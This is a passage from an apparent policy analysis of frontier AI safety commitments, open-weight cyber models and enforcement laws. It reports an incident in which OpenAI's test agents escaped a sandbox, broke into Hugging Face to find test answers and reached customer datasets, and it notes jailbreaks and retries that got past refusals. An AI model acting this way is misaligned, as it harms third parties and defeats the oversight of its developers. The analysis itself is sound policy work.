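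Even if all three premises hold, they are better reasons for limiting the promise than for dropping it. GovAI considers three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the competitor clause, or drop it and explain why. It prefers dropping the promise because using the clause would reward Anthropic for understating its own share of the risk. But Anthropic could also have promised a pause of, say, three months, long enough to alert governments and share the evidence. GovAI itself suggests further unconditional promises, such as requiring the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability.

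If every developer accepts this argument, each could refuse to pause because the others might not, even if all of them would prefer a joint pause. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is meant to help, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. GovAI argues that a company that believes only collective action will work should press harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan for policies on the speed of AI research, and Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with speed limits and outside evaluators.

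Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. That may be true, but customers and governments can't rely on Anthropic to make future sacrifices as they could rely on a clear promise.

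### Competition and the other explanations

Anthropic (2026) attributes the rewrite partly to competition, but its announcement of version 3.0 also cites ambiguous thresholds, safeguards that it could not achieve alone, and an "anti-regulatory political climate".

The thresholds were a problem because it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed them. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

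Ambiguity doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It could have kept the promise and rewritten only the tests, as it did in 2024. In that revision, it extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round three days late. The 2024 change can be explained without competition.

The cost of safeguards explains more. Anthropic found its existing safeguards affordable, but RAND considers the highest of its own standards, Security Level 5, "currently not possible". Even a company without rivals could keep a promise to meet it only by pausing indefinitely. Impossibility doesn't explain why Anthropic also turned Level 4 into a recommendation. A company might be able to afford Level 4 if its rivals also had to pay for it, but not if they didn't. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to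 its compute costs, which suggests that such safeguards can be expensive.

Several changes came shortly before a rule would have become costly or difficult to apply:

- Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the fourth safety level before training models that needed the third. It dropped that approach in March 2025, less than two months before it first activated the third level's safeguards.
- On 14 May 2025 it excluded more kinds of insiders from the third level's security standard. It activated those safeguards eight days later.
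- On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a detailed case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold and dropped that requirement.

Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, and some may have been good. For example, it argued that stolen weights were not the main danger at the third level, since many more people could misuse a model through a jailbreak than by stealing its weights. Still, the pattern suggests that Anthropic made the changes at least partly because it was approaching a threshold with burdensome requirements.

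Commercial incentives are hard to separate from competition. Even a monopolist loses sales when it delays a product, but a company with rivals may also lose customers to them, so competition strengthens the incentive not to delay. GovAI notes that when crossing a threshold is costly, a developer has a reason not to declare that it has done so.

Politics was also a factor. Anthropic had hoped that governments would require strong safeguards from all developers by the time its models became more dangerous, which would have reduced its need for a competitor clause. But Anthropic adopted a broad clause in October 2024, before the administration changed in Washington in January 2025, so politics can't explain that decision.

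The later clauses are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. Within a few weeks early that year, DeepSeek had nearly matched OpenAI's best model, a new US administration had taken office, and the Seoul deadline had arrived. The deadline explains why so many policies appeared at once, but not why they included comparisons with rivals.

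New laws may also have discouraged ambitious promises. In 2023 a company that broke its own policy mainly risked its reputation. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise only what they are sure they can do. This explanation is speculative for Anthropic, which addresses its legal duties in a separate document.

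Some revisions strengthened policies. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. Both companies made these changes while facing strong competition, so competition doesn't always push developers toward weaker rules.

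### Many rivals or one close rival?

Anthropic adopted its broad competitor clause in 2024, the year the number of developers at most twelve months behind the frontier rose from two to nine. This fits the idea that more competitors weaken promises. But the number had fallen to eight by the end of 2025, shortly before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which counts against the idea. Anthropic may have been reacting to competitors it expected in the future, but that is hard to test.

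Better evidence would come from cases where the number of rivals changed but the distance to the closest one did not. If several developers moved from two years behind the leader to ten months behind, and the leader then loosened its rules even though its closest rival had not gained on it, the number of rivals would be a likely cause. A merger between two followers could test the reverse, a fall in the number of rivals. If only the closest rival mattered, neither event should make much difference.

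The companies' own documents could also help test these explanations. When Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding despite high industry-wide risk, version 3.0 requires its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. OpenAI must announce any use of its clause. If the companies named a single close rival in these documents, that would suggest that closeness matters most. If they named a careless developer far behind them that they would not otherwise have worried about, the growing number of developers would be a better explanation.

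## What can a safety commitment achieve once a similar open-weight model is available?

A developer's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability from determined attackers only until someone publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that took less than five months. A safety commitment can still give defenders a head start, stop people who won't look for another model, and prevent accidents involving the developer's own systems.

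### Which safeguards survive publication?

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, filter their requests or ban them, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Whoever runs a copy then takes on some of this work, such as the access controls, logging and monitoring mentioned in eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Some operators, such as banks, may do this well, but criminals have no reason to do it.

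The table goes through the usual duties in a frontier safety policy.

| Duty | Before publishing the weights | After publishing them | What could partly replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Possible | Possible, but too late to prevent release | Earlier tests that include retrained versions |
| Withhold a model that crosses a threshold | Possible | Impossible | A longer period of restricted access first |
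| Protect the weights from theft | Possible | Pointless | None |
| Train the model to refuse | Possible | Users can undo it | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data |
| Filter requests and monitor use | Possible on the developer's own service | Impossible on other people's copies | Filters run by companies that host the model |
| Check and suspend users | Possible | Impossible on other people's copies | Checks by hosting companies |
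| Fix a newly found weakness | Possible | Only in new versions, since old copies remain | Warnings to users and defenders |
| Report test results and incidents | Possible | Possible, but the developer sees little of the use | Reports from outside researchers |

Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model, and it has to cover what other people could turn the model into. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 two months later. According to the GLM-5.3 model card, both use the same base model, and all the gains came from further training. Yet GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting software flaws. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had the starting point for a much better hacking model. Few could have repeated Z.ai's training, but a developer has to consider those who could when deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

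### How much time did the Mythos restriction buy?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations. The model could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing such dangers, said it could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software.

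The access program, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software. The aim was to let them fix their code before this model, or a similar one, became widely available.

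Anthropic could not control how long its head start lasted. OpenAI was preparing a similar model at the time and also planned to limit access to it. If OpenAI had published the weights instead, the head start might have lasted only weeks.

The next table uses published estimates of the capability lag to project when an open-weight model should have caught up with Mythos Preview.

| Basis for the estimate | Months after 7 April | Expected date |
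|---|---|---|
| Average lag on general tests (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 | August 2026 |
| Lag on cyber tests (AISI, July 2026) | 4–7 | August–November 2026 |
| Lag suggested in an online discussion of Mythos (April 2026) | 6–9 | October 2026–January 2027 |
| AISI's lag, plus 7 months because Mythos was ahead of trend | 11–14 | March–June 2027 |
| **Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights** | **Just under 5** | **Late August 2026** |

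The third row comes from *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, which asked whether open models were really that close. The fourth uses Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. If open-weight developers had continued along the trend, they would have needed those seven months on top of their usual lag to match it. AISI had cautioned that its own estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

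The first candidate, Kimi K3, fell well short of the best models. Moonshot launched it in July, and UK AISI tested it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders.

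GLM-5.3 came closer. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits on their own. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about open models, but outside tests also found GLM-5.3 to be strong. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular reported that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

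The two models are still not equal. In Z.ai's own evaluation, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the exploit test used for Kimi K3. Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, scored 78%. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates GLM-5.3's cyber lag at six to seven months. That lag points to January or February, before Mythos Preview, if counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, and to March or April if counted from October. The restriction probably delayed attackers' access to a broadly similar ability by a little under five months, and by longer for the hardest attacks.

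Restricting access to Mythos Preview may have provided a shorter delay before open models could match it at just finding flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased. But explaining a flaw that someone has already found is easier than discovering it, so the studies don't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

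### What did defenders do with the time?

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until maintainers fix it and users install the fix.

Attackers can exploit a flaw even after it has been fixed if users have not yet received the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 in computing. A developer that wants to give defenders a head start would therefore do better to track how many users have received fixes than how many flaws its partners have found.

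No catastrophe followed Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, concluded that even an open release of Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures later that month, he largely stood by that view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it (Lambert, 2026).

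Lambert's evidence is weaker than it looks, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months. The internet coped in September, but it might not have coped in April. It is also unclear whether open models caused the October wave, since both attackers and defenders had access to several capable models by then. There is still no good estimate of how much damage the restriction prevented.

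### How do open-weight developers assess severe risks?

Releasing open weights requires a developer to test what could happen after it loses control of the model, and OpenAI has probably come closest to doing so. Before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-resourced attacker might. It reported that even this version fell short of its High thresholds. It also compared the model with other open-weight models and found that the model might add slightly to the biology capabilities they already offered. OpenAI judged these results itself.

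Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3, whose cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", according to the model card. It delayed the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. These systems protect Z.ai's own service but not downloaded copies of the model.

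The delay was a real precaution by Z.ai, which faced strong competition and had no published safety framework. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what test result would have persuaded the company to keep the weights private. The model card contains benchmark scores and instructions for running the model but no assessment of severe risks. It also shows 410,074 downloads in a month, so Z.ai would have little hope of recalling the weights.

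Outside tests suggest the safeguards were weak even before anyone tried to remove them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. CAISI (2026) had more mixed results for GLM-5.2, which blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did but seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

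DeepSeek and Moonshot publish no frontier safety policy, and much of what the public knows about their models' dangerous abilities comes from governments. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier on short cyber tasks but did worse on long attacks. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but asking again got past the refusal. Neither its safeguards nor those of Moonshot's Kimi K3 seriously hindered the tests. AISI and CAISI have published nothing as detailed on these models' biological risks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

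Mistral, which has no framework either, told Axios that it leaves safety controls to the businesses that use its models. That may suit customers who want safeguards, but it doesn't address people who don't want any.

Meta has a safety framework and now keeps its best models closed. It can therefore again monitor how people use its best models and suspend access to them, but it cannot do this for the Llama models it has already published.

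### The case for openness and the letters of summer 2026

Kimi K3 set off a public argument in July 2026, when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were worried about such models. Critics, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, replied that more scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition.

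The open letter of 24 July that defended distillation also urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories argued that closed models aren't inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and outsiders can't always see them fail. Willison quotes their warning that relying on a few providers creates "single points of failure". Earlier that month, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, which supported the signatories' argument because the break-in didn't depend on any developer publishing weights.

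Outside scrutiny is a strong argument for openness. Researchers with the weights can study a model's internal workings, try to remove its safeguards and repeat one another's experiments. Some of AISI's safety research requires this access. Customers also benefit because they can keep sensitive data on their own computers and a provider can't change or withdraw the model they depend on.

Defenders use open models too. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Glasswing's members found more, but a small team outside Glasswing could use GLM-5.3 without permission. The cost is also lower, for attackers as well as defenders. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated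 $46 with GLM-5.2.

The concern extends beyond price to power. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, published in June, objected that the US government and Anthropic had both shown they could restrict what others do with frontier models. Glasswing is an example. However sensible its choices were, Anthropic, a private company, decided which banks and software makers would get the world's best defensive tool, and everyone else had to wait.

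In his reply, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He added that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals from using them. He agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. His main proposal was mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He conceded that such testing would have to include China to be effective.

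A third text, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. In it, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. It dealt with a different problem, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, whose companies had just taken opposite sides on the open-weights letter, both signed it.

All sides had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Their disagreement was narrower than the headlines suggested. The signatories expected broad access to help people develop safeguards, while Amodei thought it at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more could easily differ between software and biology.

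### When does one unguarded model undo everyone's restraint?

An unguarded model undermines other developers' safeguards most when an attacker can choose freely between models and needs only one. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse AI, and every developer blocks 95% of them, so 50 succeed. Then someone publishes an equally capable model without safeguards. If 100 of the 1,000 are determined enough to switch, all 100 succeed, along with 5% of the remaining 900, for a total of 145. The other developers' safeguards still stop 855 people, but they would stop nobody if everyone switched.

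So the value of continued restraint depends on who would switch to the open-weight model and how much harm they could do with it. Because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, running it takes expensive hardware, but renting access from a hosting company is much easier. Opportunists may not bother to switch, but professional criminals and governments will, and they are the most likely to cause a disaster.

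While open models lack an ability, a closed developer's safeguards still keep it from anyone who can't bypass them or steal the weights. But this protection lasts only until open models catch up. AISI's estimate of how long that takes on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Using the midpoints, the time to prepare for each new ability fell by almost a third, from eight months to about five and a half.

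Biology is the hardest case. Software makers can fix a flaw in days or weeks, so a few months' head start is useful to them. Amodei worries that an attacker could use AI to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to develop and distribute. If he is right, a five-month head start would achieve little on its own, and a single careless release could undo the restraint of every other developer. A promise to withhold models that could help with such an attack would need to cover everyone able to publish one, but four of the ten developers closest to the frontier in August 2026 had never made that promise.

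Each developer's precautions still help prevent accidents, because nobody chooses the most dangerous model on purpose. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, but that gives OpenAI no reason to supervise its own agents less closely. Better supervision at OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in even if every other developer had published its model weights.

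## Who can enforce a voluntary commitment, and against whom?

A published safety policy is usually not a contract, because nobody gives the developer anything in return for it. Anyone who wants to enforce one therefore needs a law that makes the policy binding or a law against misleading people. Both kinds of law exist, but they mainly reach large American companies. No developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty for breaking its frontier safety policy.

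### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "large frontier developer" must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is in this category if it meets two tests:

- it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or has started to, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
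- it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A developer's affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's total. The law firm Steptoe thinks major investors might count too. That could bring a well-funded start-up under the law, though a minority investor doesn't usually control a company.

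Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. The attorney general must show that the developer broke its own framework, failed to publish a required document or report a serious incident, or made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. A developer accused of making a misleading statement has a defense if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

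Under SB 53, a framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds and the risks of using models inside the company, but each developer still sets its own thresholds. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore does much more to make developers keep their current commitments than to stop them from weakening those commitments. The imaginary developer that promised outside testing in January and made it optional in June would have broken the law by skipping a test in May. After the June change, it could have skipped tests legally, provided it had published the new framework and a justification on time.

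Legislators softened the bill before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith defense, and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier draft would also have required outside audits starting in 2030.

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026), OpenAI said it was complying with the law and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. California would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it is not publicly known to have sought a penalty under SB 53 from anyone.

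### New York's RAISE Act

New York can't yet enforce its equivalent law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its thresholds are the same as California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

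New York's law requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator can also add reporting rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote.

The amendments removed an annual independent audit, special protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also removed a clause that covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer had spent more than $5 million on one such model and more than $100 million in total. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, spent $141 million on research compute in a year. The amended act probably doesn't cover MiniMax, but the original might have, regardless of its models' training compute, if Anthropic is right and New York had counted that spending.

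### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't repeal any state law. Cooley notes that the California and New York acts remain law until Congress or a court intervenes.

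A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

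Neither draft is known to have become law by early December 2026. Overriding state laws wouldn't necessarily weaken enforcement, since the power to block a model could restrain a developer far more than a $1 million penalty could. General consumer law might also remain in force, because it doesn't target AI development.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company broke the Act intentionally or negligently. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission is not known to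 have fined a model developer yet.

Breaking the voluntary Code of Practice isn't an offense in itself, but the Commission can take a company's Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has the same legal duties as the signatories and must find another way to show that it meets them.

Under the EU AI Act, publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt a developer from the safety duties if the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. It could therefore apply those duties to DeepSeek or Moonshot if they offer their models in the EU, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

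### Misleading customers and investors

Laws against deceptive business practices have no compute threshold, so they can apply to a start-up as well as to Google. A state generally has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people. A broken promise isn't always deceptive, because the company may have meant it at the time. A claim about current practice, such as "we monitor every test", is easier to disprove.

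The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under such a law in June 2026 and is also trying to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The suit is mainly about harm to ChatGPT users. But Tokenfeed, a small news site, reports that Florida also accuses OpenAI of devoting 1% to 2% of its computing power to safety instead of the 20% it had promised. A ruling on that claim could help show whether a voluntary commitment of resources is enforceable.

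People who have been harmed can also sue for "negligent undertaking", one of the claims in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Under this doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect others must take reasonable care. The plaintiff generally has to show physical harm, and either that the careless effort increased the danger or that someone relied on it. This potential liability makes safety promises riskier for the companies that make them.

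Investors can sue if a false statement costs them money. Under the main American antifraud rule, they must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, but they don't have to prove this if the statement was in the registration document for a share sale. Anthropic filed an amended registration in November 2026, so it could soon face this stricter liability for what it tells investors about safety.

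Investor law also applies to some Chinese developers, since Alibaba's shares trade in New York and those of Z.ai and MiniMax in Hong Kong. But it protects shareholders rather than the public, and shareholders may welcome a risky release that makes money.

### Staff, customers, insurers and auditors

Outsiders rarely learn of a broken promise unless someone inside the company tells them. SB 53 bars developers with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the authorities. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment without the report. These protections may be more valuable than the act's penalties, but they cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other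 employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A large customer can write safety duties into its contract and claim damages if the developer breaks them. That doesn't help people who never bought anything from the developer but suffer from its accidents.

Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them, but only for risks they would otherwise insure. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's registration document that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Insurers may therefore have more influence over ordinary accidents than over the disasters that frontier safety policies address.

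Neither state law requires outside audits, and the White House accord requires them but sets no penalties. An auditor can discover that a company has broken its policy, but someone else has to punish the company, which is difficult if the audit stays confidential.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet through a flaw in OpenAI's systems. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in.

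About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, but SB 53 did not require it to report the break-in. The state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The law has four categories of "critical safety incident":

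| Category | Did the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No known harm of this kind |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

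The fourth category arguably applies because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not ask the models to escape. But a prosecutor would still have to show deception and a higher catastrophic risk.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. Its narrow proposal covered conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information.

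Criminal law is also hard to apply here. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that had done the same thing would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in.

### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials turned to more general laws. In August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

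OpenAI's safety promises are central to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, even though its cover doesn't cite SB 53, the law that makes a published framework binding. The cover cites two other laws, including the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The state also says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

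The other law covers public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, so a state could also bring one against a developer that had promised nothing.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000 in total. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million people misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A court order that restricted OpenAI's testing could cost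 the company more than $400,000.

The state also says that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents and obstructed the investigation. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general.

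California also had a binding agreement with OpenAI from 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. In it, the company promised to have a committee review each model's safety and security. Attorney General Rob Bonta signed the agreement when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring. A government can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty this way only when the developer needs its permission for something.

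### The private suit against five developers

Four days before California sued, advocacy groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They want a court to halt further development of frontier models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't require them to show that a company broke its safety policy.

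The groups begin with the break-in and similar incidents, then quote the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous and have no realistic plan to control them.

Private plaintiffs under this law must show that the practice cost them money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups. They also can't collect the civil penalties available to the state. But a win could affect five developers at once, all of them American.

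### Does enforcement make developers promise less?

Suppose a safety promise is worth $5 million a year to a developer in public trust and easier recruitment, and the developer has a 10% chance of breaking it. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $100,000, so the promise is still worthwhile. With a $600 million fine, the expected cost is $60 million, so the developer would have to reduce its chance of breaking the promise to below about 0.8% or drop the promise. A large fine could therefore make a developer more careful or less willing to promise anything, depending on which is cheaper.

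Some evidence suggests that developers have reacted in the second way. OpenAI and Anthropic both set out their legal duties in separate documents from their more ambitious voluntary policies. Anthropic dropped its pause promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and it calls the goals in its safety roadmap nonbinding. OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project also shows how ambiguous wording can help a company accused of breaking its framework.

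But the timing of other changes counts against this explanation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all took rivals into account in their policies before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law's penalties are also small for companies this large. OpenAI asked for a broader law, though a law, unlike OpenAI's own promises, would also bind its rivals. The new promises of 2026 are weak evidence either way, because neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call has penalties.

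So far, enforcement has probably changed how developers word and organize their promises more than it has weakened their safety work. The private suit could similarly discourage other executives from giving frank estimates of the danger, if lawyers can use a chief executive's estimate against the company.

Lawmakers can reduce the incentive by setting a minimum that applies whatever a developer promises. The EU AI Act does this by requiring developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. New York's original ban on unreasonably dangerous deployments would have done the same. SB 53 requires a framework and some disclosure, so a covered developer can't stay silent, but it can still set lenient thresholds.

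### Which developers can each means reach?

The table assumes that the large American company has passed 10²⁶ FLOP and that the European and Chinese developers have not.

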